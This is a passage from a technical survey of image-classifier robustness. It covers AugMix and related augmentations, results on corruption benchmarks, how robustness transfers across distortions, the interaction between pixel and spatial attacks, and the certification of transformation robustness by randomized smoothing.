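The second term is 0 and the third is about 0.087, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $(0.116 + 0 + 0.087)/3 \approx 0.068$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

A KL divergence between two predictions can grow without limit, so one badly distorted image could dominate a batch. The Jensen–Shannon version can't do this. Each prediction makes up a third of $M$, so no ratio inside the logarithms exceeds 3 and the divergence stays below $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. (Hendrycks and colleagues give the logarithm of the number of classes as the limit, which is looser when there are more than three classes.)

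### Results on corrupted images

To keep the tests fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations from AugMix, along with Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. They trimmed AutoAugment in the same way for comparison. AugMix's gains on the brightness and contrast corruptions therefore came without direct training on those changes, although they don't list two related operations, AutoContrast and Equalize, as removed.

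The table averages the results of four network designs on the CIFAR versions of the benchmarks, which use plain error rates instead of comparing with AlexNet. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. The adversarial training is against pixel changes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean error | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error | CIFAR-10-P flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
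| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| AutoAugment, trimmed | 5.0% | 26.0% | 52.5% | 4.3% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 52.6% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% | 55.2% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 38.3% | 1.6% |

AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10-C) without raising the error on clean images. The adversarially trained networks' error on CIFAR-10-C was almost as high as that of standard networks, mostly because they made so many errors on clean images. Corruption added about 10 percentage points to the error of the adversarially trained networks, compared with 24 for standard training and 7 for AugMix.

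On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks. All columns after the first are relative to AlexNet, and lower is better throughout.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Brightness CE | Contrast CE | mFR | Rotation flips | Shift flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 | 65 | 79 | 57.2 | 53 | 43 |
| AutoAugment, trimmed | 22.8% | 72.7 | 56 | 70 | 51.7 | 44 | 40 |
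| Blur before downsampling (Zhang) | 23.0% | 73.4 | 56 | 68 | 51.2 | 43 | 34 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 | 58 | 58 | 37.4 | 32 | 25 |

AugMix had the best overall scores of the four and a large gain on contrast. On brightness, it did slightly worse than trimmed AutoAugment and Zhang's anti-aliasing blur. Its lower flip rates for rotation and shifts are less surprising because those operations stayed in its training.

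Training on style-transferred ImageNet photographs as well lowered the mCE further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

Later tests found smaller gains from AugMix on ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists an mCE of 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50 and 72.8 with AugMix, a gain of 4 points instead of 12. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) reports almost no gain, from 69.37 to 69.34, though possibly on a different scale. Training time may explain part of the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues mention 180 passes through the data only for AugMix and AutoAugment, and their AugMix network was 77.6% accurate on clean photographs, compared with 76.2% for the one in *Suppress and Diversify*. The large ImageNet gain seems to depend on the training recipe, whereas the CIFAR gain has held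 up well.

### Which parts of AugMix matter

Hendrycks and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a Wide ResNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain + consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains + consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

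Random variety accounts for about 10 of the 16 points of improvement on CIFAR-10-C. The trimmed AutoAugment policy, which uses operations from the same family but was optimised for clean accuracy, did much worse than random choice, leaving the same network with an error of 23.9%. On ImageNet-C the searched policy did better, with an mCE of 72.7 compared with 76.1 for random chains.

More mixing isn't always better either. Combining AugMix with Mixup raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

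### The missing worst-case tests

None of these numbers measures how many images a model classifies correctly under every corruption. With an average error of 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C, AugMix could misclassify anywhere from 12.5% to 100% of the images in at least one of their 75 versions. Researchers could calculate the exact figure from predictions they already have by counting an image as correct only when all 75 predictions are right, but papers on corruption robustness don't normally report it.

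The larger gap is the lack of a search over angles or brightness levels. Hendrycks and colleagues report no such search for AugMix, and no grid-search test of an AugMix or RandAugment network over rotation or brightness was found, though one may exist. *RandAugment* focuses on clean accuracy. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) comes closer by combining RandAugment with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and reports 55.46% robust accuracy, but its attacks perturb individual pixels rather than rotate the image or change its overall brightness.

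It is hard to predict how well networks trained with AugMix or RandAugment would do on a rotation test. AugMix has a consistency penalty, and Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml found that adding a similar one to random rotations clearly raised grid accuracy. But their networks trained on complete rotations, while AugMix mostly produces faint rotated copies on top of an upright picture. RandAugment applies complete rotations, but it has no penalty and spreads its training over 14 operations. Both should do better than a standard network, but it would be surprising if either matched one trained specifically on rotations.

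### DeepAugment and PixMix

AugMix can only recombine operations that somebody has programmed. Two later methods make stranger changes. DeepAugment (2021) passes an image through a network that normally outputs another image, and disturbs the network's internal features. According to Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, this produces visually diverse distortions. PixMix (2022) mixes training images with fractals and with feature visualisations, which are patterns generated from a network to show what its internal features respond to. PixMix therefore adds complex structure from outside the original photograph, which AugMix does not.

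Yoo and Yoon compared them under one set-up. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.54 | 74.58 | 69.37 |
| RandAugment | 19.65 | 66.95 | 66.88 |
| AugMix | 15.24 | 63.47 | 69.34 |
| DeepAugment | 31.92 | 62.51 | 56.68 |
| PixMix | 10.57 | 61.51 | 61.51 |

PixMix performed best on both sets of small images, and DeepAugment performed best on ImageNet-C. (PixMix's two identical scores may be a coincidence or a copying error.) DeepAugment slightly increased the error on CIFAR-10-C, but it raised accuracy there from 86.6% to 88.7% when Siedel and colleagues enlarged the images before applying it and combined it with AugMix. Its usefulness may therefore depend on image size.

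### Why training on other changes helps

It isn't obvious why training on posterised photographs, which have fewer colour levels, should prepare a network for fog. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be true.

Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise variety. A network can memorise one fixed distortion but not an endless supply of random ones, so it has to learn features that most of them leave intact. The gain from random chains of augmentations alone supports this explanation.

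Another possible explanation is that AugMix makes networks rely less on fine details, which noise can easily destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues added wave patterns to the CIFAR-10 test images, one at a time, from broad gradients to very fine stripes. A standard network tolerated the broad patterns but had error rates above 80% on fine ones. An AugMix network did much better on medium and fine patterns. A uniform brightness change is the broadest pattern possible, so this explanation would also fit AugMix's modest gain on brightness.

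Networks may also rely too much on texture. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training a ResNet-50 on both ordinary ImageNet photographs and versions repainted in other styles lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 69.3. Repainting scrambles the texture but keeps the shapes, so the network has to use shape. However, Yang, Shi and colleagues cite a large 2024 evaluation in which several assumptions of this kind did not hold.

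Yoo and Yoon offer a more mathematical account based on flat minima. Training ends at a minimum, a set of parameters where the loss is low. The minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Models at flat minima often perform better on new data.

Their argument begins by translating changes to the parameters into changes to the image. Take a model with one parameter that computes $f(x) = \theta x$, with $\theta = 3$ and $x = 2$. Raising $\theta$ by 0.1 changes the output from 6 to 6.2, and so does leaving $\theta$ alone and raising $x$ by about 0.067. For a real network, Yoo and Yoon give a radius within which some image change reproduces the effect of any parameter change of length up to $\gamma$:

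$$\|\delta\| \le \max_{x} \frac{\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}}{\sigma^{x}_{\min}}\,\gamma$$

Here $\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}$ is the output's strongest response to a change in the parameters, and $\sigma^{x}_{\min}$ is its weakest response to a change in the image. In the toy model they are 2 and 3, which again gives $\frac{2}{3} \times 0.1 \approx 0.067$.

Suppose that augmentation covers every image within some distance of each training image, and that the network reaches a low loss on all of them. By the translation, the loss must also be low for all sufficiently small parameter changes, so the minimum is flat. Yoo and Yoon derive an upper bound on the expected loss under a new distribution. The bound has three parts: the loss on the augmented training images, a term for how much the new distribution differs from the old one, and a complexity term that shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider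 neighbourhood.

The theory makes the strong assumption that augmented images cover a neighbourhood of the original, which for a 32 × 32 colour image is a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Rotations and shifts together have only three parameters, so they can't fill this ball, and even AugMix has only about a dozen continuous settings per blend. Yoo and Yoon check how many augmented images lie close to the original, but this doesn't show that those images cover every direction.

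Yoo and Yoon's measurements support the link to flatness better than the link to closeness. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix images lay within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original, compared with 3.8% for RandAugment, 0.12% for PixMix and 0.01% for DeepAugment. They conclude that denser coverage brings larger gains, but PixMix had by far the lowest corruption error on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment covered the area around the original images about equally densely, but only DeepAugment helped.

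One of the three flatness measures, which averages the loss over nearby parameter settings, matches the corruption errors much better. By this measure, PixMix is the flattest on CIFAR-10, at 0.37, followed by RandAugment (0.46), AugMix (0.52), DeepAugment (0.71) and standard training (1.01). The corruption errors follow roughly the same order, except that RandAugment and AugMix swap places and DeepAugment does worse than its flatness suggests. But DeepAugment is the flattest of all by another measure, so the conclusion depends on how flatness is measured. The evidence shows that augmentations that improve corruption robustness tend to produce flatter minima, but not that flatness causes the improvement.

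### Corruption results from 2025 and 2026

Siedel and colleagues claim the best results on small images as of late 2025. In each training pass, their method replaces about half of the original images with synthetic ones, drawn from a million that a diffusion model generated. It then repaints some of the real and synthetic images in the styles of 1,000 paintings and applies TrivialAugment, which picks random operations in an even simpler way than RandAugment. The repainting made the synthetic images score worse on a standard automatic measure of image quality but made them more useful for training. Siedel and colleagues suggest that it replaces unrealistic textures while leaving good shapes.

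With a few further additions, such as random noise and erased patches, a Wide ResNet reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. The previous best method, NoisyMix, which builds on AugMix and its consistency loss, reached 92.8% and 72.8% after equally long training. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet-C, at 50.15% (50.86% in the abstract) against 41.31%. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs in their comparisons, so the lead of less than one point on CIFAR-10-C is weak evidence of an improvement, but the lead on Tiny ImageNet-C is much too large for this to matter.

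Pretraining can matter as much as augmentation. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Without any special augmentation, it scored 54.6% on Tiny ImageNet-C, higher than the best small network scored with it. Adding their method raised the transformer's score to 62.0%. The transformer had an advantage because Tiny ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) also cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset can make it substantially more robust than training from scratch.

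Yang, Shi and colleagues used ImageNet-C to test a method that changes the network instead of the images. Early in training, it keeps the half of the first-stage filters whose responses change least when the image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the filters it kept. This lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 72.4 and that of an AugMix network from 72.8 to 68.1, but reduced the clean accuracy of each by more than one point.

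A better network and training recipe made a bigger difference. The same ResNet-50 design had an mCE of 66.5 with a modern recipe that includes stronger augmentation. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, had an mCE of 53.6, or 50.7 with the filter method.

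## Whether the robustness carries over to other attacks

An attacker can choose changes that the defender did not anticipate in training. AugMix's results suggest that this may not matter much, since the method more than halved the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without training on the test corruptions. But an earlier experiment found almost no transfer from trained corruptions to new ones, even between two types of noise that look alike to people.

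### Transfer between distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, including rotation, blur, low contrast and noise, and tested every network on all of them. Each network was much more accurate than human volunteers on the distortion it was trained on, although the volunteers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few of the others and reduced it on some.

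Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more kinds of image didn't help. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on everything except one type of noise. Both did well on the eight kinds of image in their training but got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

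However, Geirhos and colleagues applied only one distortion to each image, which gives much less variety than AugMix's blends.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation that fits both results. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on blends of images altered by one type of operation and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations helped a lot, but colour operations didn't help at all. None of the operations was a blur, but overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an image that looks blurred.

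To test this idea more widely, they measured how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. They took an ordinary network's last hidden layer, $\hat f$, and recorded how much a transformation $t$ changes it on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest of 100,000 augmentations $a$ drawn from the scheme:

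$$d = \min_{a} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

Suppose $f$ has only two numbers and a corruption sits at (4, 0). A narrow scheme that always lands on (2, 0) has a distance of 2. A broad scheme that lands on (4, 1), (-4, 3) and (0, -6) has a distance of 1, although its average is much further away. Mintun and colleagues use the nearest sample because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

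Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine common operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. Brightness was an exception, so the measure is of little use for one of the simplest light transformations. They suspect that their features represent brightness poorly because overall brightness varies so much between images.

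This weakens the evidence from AugMix's tests. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that matched the test corruptions, but kept others that produce similar pictures. Mintun and colleagues therefore created 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like the standard ones. They set the strengths so that the corruptions were about equally hard for a standard network. The table gives the error rates.

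| Training | ImageNet, standard corruptions | ImageNet, dissimilar corruptions | CIFAR-10, standard corruptions | CIFAR-10, dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | not tested | not tested |

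AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on ImageNet and 70% on CIFAR-10. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, had matched AugMix on ImageNet's standard corruptions but kept only 1.1 of its 8.8 points. These averages support the claim by Yang, Shi and colleagues that augmentation consistently improves corruption robustness, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which corruptions the test includes.

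The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. AugMix lowered the ImageNet error on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 76.4%, but on one new type of noise it lowered the error from 68.6% to 43.2%. That noise resembles impulse noise, so it arguably shouldn't have counted as dissimilar. Without it and a checkerboard pattern, AugMix's gain over standard training shrinks to about three percentage points.

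So some robustness does transfer to unfamiliar changes, mostly with broad mixtures, but the usual benchmarks overstate it. All of these scores are average-case. Engstrom and colleagues' results allow a small worst-case comparison. When ordinary training, which contains no rotations, also left out the usual random crops, accuracy under a grid search over rotations alone fell from 24.7% to 18.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.0% to 34.2% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy also fell, by about two and five points respectively, so some of the loss is not specific to rotation. Training on shifts seems to give some protection against rotations, but much less than training on random rotations and shifts together, which gave 76.3% on CIFAR-10.

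### Pixel-trained networks under rotation and translation

Norm-bounded attacks and light transformations differ much more than two types of noise do. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on networks adversarially trained against L∞ pixel changes, for MNIST and CIFAR-10 only.

| Network | Clean | One random transformation | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only | Grid, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
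| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely orthogonal, meaning that a network's robustness to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its robustness to the other. This fits the CIFAR-10 results well. The pixel-trained network did slightly worse than the standard network under each transformation alone and slightly better under both together, but was nearly useless in either case.

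On MNIST, pixel training clearly did harm, and nearly all of it came from shifts. Under one random shift, the pixel-trained network was still 93.7% accurate, five points below the standard one, but under the worst shift found by search it was 56 points below. The first-order attack alone would not have revealed this harm, since it left the pixel-trained network with 81.2% accuracy and the standard one with 79.8%.

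Robustness does carry over in some cases. Training against pixel attacks also gave robustness to the small colour changes of ReColorAdv, but not to large hue shifts. The best entry in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up withstood both the spatial and the pixel attacks, but only on an easy two-class task.

### Why the two kinds of robustness might conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple artificial task no classifier can have both. The label $y$ is +1 or -1 with equal probability. Each "image" has one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

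$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, 1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. Take $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, so that $\eta = 0.02$. The strong feature has mean +1 or -1 and standard deviation 0.5, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A single weak feature is almost pure noise, but the sum of all 10,000 weak features has mean +200 or -200 and standard deviation 100, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time.

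A pixel attack that can change every value by $2\eta = 0.04$ shifts the average of the sum from +200 to -200, so a classifier that uses the sum is wrong 97.7% of the time. The same attack only slightly lowers the accuracy of a classifier that uses just the strong feature $x_0$, to about 97.3%. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist pixel changes.

Rotations and shifts do the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh treat them as rearrangements that can move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions, with $N = 49$ for shifts of up to three pixels each way. A classifier that reads one fixed position now finds a weak feature there and can at best guess. It could ignore all 49 positions and add up the rest, which loses almost no accuracy, but then the pixel attack defeats it. Their theorem covers every possible classifier $f$:

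$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\text{pixel}}(f) + R_{\text{spatial}}(f)\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N})$$

where $R$ is the error rate under each attack. Always giving the same answer already achieves an average error of one half, so with large $N$ nothing does much better.

The proof depends on the strong feature being impossible to find once it has moved, because the noise around it is about as large as the feature. A wheel on a fire truck, by contrast, still looks like a wheel three pixels further left. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. People also cope with small pixel changes and small rotations at the same time. The theorem is more useful as a guess about what current networks do. If pixel training makes a network depend on a few strong features at particular positions, the MNIST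 network's collapse under shifts is roughly what one would expect.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained real networks against both kinds of attack. One version trained on whichever attack did more harm to each image, and another trained on all the attacks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error rates of these networks were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks trained against a single attack. That increase is noticeable but far from the near-total conflict in the theorem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their pixel attacks from several random points, so some of their accuracies may be too high. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also treats the two kinds of robustness as goals a defender has to balance.

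Averaging the outputs of two networks, one trained against pixel attacks and the other against rotations, may produce a classifier that resists neither. Suppose there are two labels, and a pixel attack leaves the pixel-trained network with a probability of 0.7 on the correct one but lowers the rotation-trained network's probability to 0.01. The average is 0.355, so the combined classifier chooses the wrong label.

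### Pixel changes on top of a rotation

An attacker can combine a rotation with a pixel change. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD on images that they had also rotated and shifted, and found that the losses of accuracy roughly add up, which is bad for the defender. If each attack alone fools 30% of the images, the two together could fool as few as 30%, when they succeed on the same images. They would fool 51% if their successes were independent, and 60% if the losses add up. Additive losses mean that either the two attacks mostly fool different images, or the combination fools images that survive each attack alone.

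In that test, the attacker could use the full allowance for both changes. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who must split one budget between them, for example by using half of the allowed pixel change and half of the allowed spatial change. For linear classifiers and two Lp norms, they prove that splitting the budget is no better for the attacker than spending it all on the stronger attack. If the first attack at full strength reduces the correct label's lead by 4 and the second reduces it by 6, half of each reduces it by 2 + 3 = 5, which is less than the second achieves alone.

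Sharing the budget does help the attacker when rotations and shifts are involved. An attacker with half the spatial budget can still choose among many positions and may do nearly as much damage as with the full budget. If half the spatial budget reduces the lead by 5 instead of 3, the shared attack reduces it by 2 + 5 = 7. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in their artificial task, the shared attack is strictly stronger against linear classifiers that give the strong feature the largest weight, and they report the same pattern in neural networks trained on real data. A classifier can therefore pass separate tests against pixel changes and rotations and still fail when weaker versions of the two are combined.

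### Augmentation alone against pixel attacks

Varied augmentation is faster than adversarial training because it doesn't search for adversarial examples. Some papers seem to show that it also makes models robust to pixel perturbations, but most of this robustness disappears under better attacks.

The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can easily miss harmful changes. Suppose the loss rises slightly to the right of the starting point and then falls again, while a high peak lies to the left. FGSM steps right, past the small rise, and the image appears robust. An attack with many small steps and several random starting points has a much better chance of finding the peak.

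During training, a network can learn to make its gradients unhelpful to attacks, which researchers call gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network with gradient attacks in three norms, and it appeared to resist all three. But it had learned to mask its gradients for two of the norms, and attacks that don't use gradients lowered its accuracy to 52%.

In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a range of augmentations on CIFAR-10 and argue that combining diverse ones is the key to pixel robustness. Their results also show that measured robustness depends heavily on the test used. The soft labels in the table replace the correct class's target of 1 with a value such as 0.9 and spread the rest over the other classes.

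| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| RandAugment | 92.6% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| RandAugment, soft labels | 92.4% | 43.5% | 22.1% |
| Random erasing and AugMix, soft labels | 92.6% | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| The same with a trained generator | 92.3% | 54.6% | 48.8% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The plain RandAugment network was 86.7% accurate on test images altered by geometric changes such as rotation and cropping, but it misclassified almost every image under PGD. Its average-case robustness to everyday changes gave it practically no protection against pixel attacks.

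Soft labels raised the model's FGSM accuracy by 37 points without any new images, but the resulting accuracy fell by about half under PGD. This drop suggests that much of the gain was an artefact of FGSM being a one-step attack. Wang and colleagues treat the gain as real and attribute it to soft labels smoothing the boundary between classes.

Their own method, in the fifth row, does contain a search. Before the main training, they train a generator network to produce pixel changes of up to 0.03 that raise a classifier's loss. They give that classifier new random parameters at every pass so that the generator doesn't specialise. They then freeze the generator and use it as one more augmentation. Doing the search earlier saves time. The main training took about seven hours, compared with nearly eleven for adversarial training.

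The PGD column looks doubtful. Ten well-chosen steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as one step within the same limit, yet the adversarially trained network did 19 points better under PGD than under FGSM. Wang and colleagues explain its high PGD score by its training on that attack, but this doesn't explain why a single step lowers its accuracy more. On CIFAR-100, all eleven methods in their comparison scored higher under PGD than under FGSM. Unless the two attacks had different limits, the PGD attack was not working properly. Their other attacks were a randomised version of FGSM, the gradient method CW, and one that alters single pixels. They didn't use AutoAttack, the standard sequence of four attacks behind RobustBench, so the 48.8% is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower considerably.

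*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much lower the score might be under a different attack. The study used satellite and aerial images that record hundreds of narrow colour bands. On one dataset, the same adversarially trained network scored 83.9% under CW, 34.2% under PGD with 50 steps, and 27.5% under AutoAttack.

### Augmentation inside adversarial training

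Augmentation can still help a defender who keeps the search. Three earlier papers had found that augmentations beyond random crops didn't improve adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, traced the problem partly to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. Augmentation slows this down. To turn that into a gain, they combined it with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters:

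$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

The averaged network $\theta'$ mostly reflects the last thousand or so training steps. Averaging works best when the networks it combines are all about equally robust, and augmentation helps keep them so.

The best augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. With averaging, it raised robust accuracy by about three points over random crops, compared with 0.9 points for Mixup. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 60.07% accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 8/255, up from 57.20% for the previous best without extra data. They tested it with long gradient attacks and several restarts, so this number is much more trustworthy than the 68% in the table above. Each training step still included a ten-step gradient search, so augmentation added a few points to what the search achieved but didn't replace it.

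Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, wanted resistance to pixel attacks and to changes of contrast in the same network. They train on an adversarial image $x + \delta^*$ and add AugMix's consistency loss over three versions of the picture:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}\big(p(x);\, p(x_{\text{aug}});\, p(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

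Here $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $x_{\text{aug}}$ is an augmented copy. The search for $\delta^*$ is PGD with seven steps.

On chest X-rays, plain adversarial training was still 3 to 5 points more accurate under the stronger pixel attacks, but its probabilities became unreliable when the contrast changed. The combined method did well on both. On lung ultrasound, the combined method gave up some accuracy on clean images but kept over 70% accuracy at the largest pixel limit tested. An earlier combination that applied the ordinary loss to clean images kept around 30%. These results suggest that the conflict between pixel robustness and robustness to mild everyday changes can be small in practice.

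The tests were fairly mild, however. The only attack was PGD with 20 steps, and the contrast changes were fixed shifts also used in training. On mammograms, even the undefended network kept over half of its accuracy when the attack could change pixels by more than 30 times the limit used in adversarial training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack, but an attack too weak for images of this size would produce the same result.

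### Larger models

Scale seems to help with average-case transfer. Mintun and colleagues used their dissimilar corruptions to test several networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation. A large network pretrained on loosely labelled images had an error of 38.1% on the standard corruptions and 39.2% on the dissimilar ones. The best augmented ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, was 3 points behind on the standard set but 9 points behind on the dissimilar one. The networks differ in size and design as well as training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

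Vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 don't show the same progress in the worst case. In tests by Wani and colleagues, larger models were no more stable than smaller ones. Those tests covered shifts separately from padding and cropping. An attacker could combine these changes with a slight rotation and a change of brightness. As with rotations and shifts on MNIST, the combination may fool the model on images it classifies correctly under each change alone.

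It is therefore still unknown whether scale has narrowed the worst-case gap for such combinations. A full search would require a lot of computation, since adding 21 brightness levels to the 775-point grid makes 16,275 versions of every image. Trying ten random combinations on each of 1,000 images takes only 10,000 queries, and on the older networks this revealed a large part of the problem.

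## Guarantees over a range of transformations

A grid search that finds no harmful angle doesn't prove that none exists, because a classifier that is right at 10 and 12 degrees may still be wrong at 11. A finer grid narrows the gaps but still leaves angles untested. Certified accuracy is stricter because it counts an image only if a proof, or a statistical bound with a stated confidence, guarantees the right label for every transformation in the range.

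A program can check every whole-pixel shift in a given range. It can check rotations the same way if each new pixel copies its nearest neighbour, because a range of angles then produces only finitely many different images. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, report that an earlier method, VeriVis, certified rotations of up to 2 degrees on ImageNet this way, taking 714 seconds per image. Bilinear interpolation instead averages four neighbouring pixels, so pixel values change continuously with the angle and enumeration is no longer feasible.

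### From random copies to a guaranteed range

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee out of random transformations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed its best-known form in 2019 for random pixel noise, and Fischer and colleagues extended it to parameters such as angles. For brightness it works as follows:

1. Draw many brightness shifts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
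2. Add each shift to the image and run an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on every copy.
3. Output the most frequent label. This majority vote is the smoothed classifier.
4. Compute from the vote shares how far an attacker could shift the brightness without changing the outcome.

If the most frequent label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the outcome can't change for any shift up to

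$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, for example, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With $\sigma = 0.3$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

$$r = 0.15 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.38$$

so no shift of up to 0.38 of the pixel range, lighter or darker, changes the vote.

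This number comes from the worst case, in which the base classifier is right on 90% of the copies and makes all its errors on the brightest 10% of the shifts, those above 0.38. If an attacker first brightens the image by 0.38, the random shifts are centred on that boundary and half of the copies get the wrong label. If the attacker's shift is any smaller, most copies still get the right label. A base classifier whose 10% of errors fall elsewhere would label at least as many copies correctly under the same attack.

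The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the base classifier may still mislabel the image at some brightness within the range. The vote may also be consistently wrong, which is why certified accuracy counts only images that are both certified and correctly labelled.

### Confidence bounds and training

Computing $p_A$ exactly would take infinitely many copies, so the program estimates it from a sample. To be safe, it replaces $p_A$ with a lower confidence bound and $p_B$ with an upper one. *Position* (2025), a critique of what such certificates mean for security, gives the formula with these bounds. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the right label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the certified shift falls from 0.38 to about 0.33.

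The number of copies also limits how large $r$ can be. If all 1,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.993 and $r$ is 0.74. With 100,000 unanimous copies, $r$ is 1.14. If the sample is too small to determine the most probable class, the smoothed classifier abstains.

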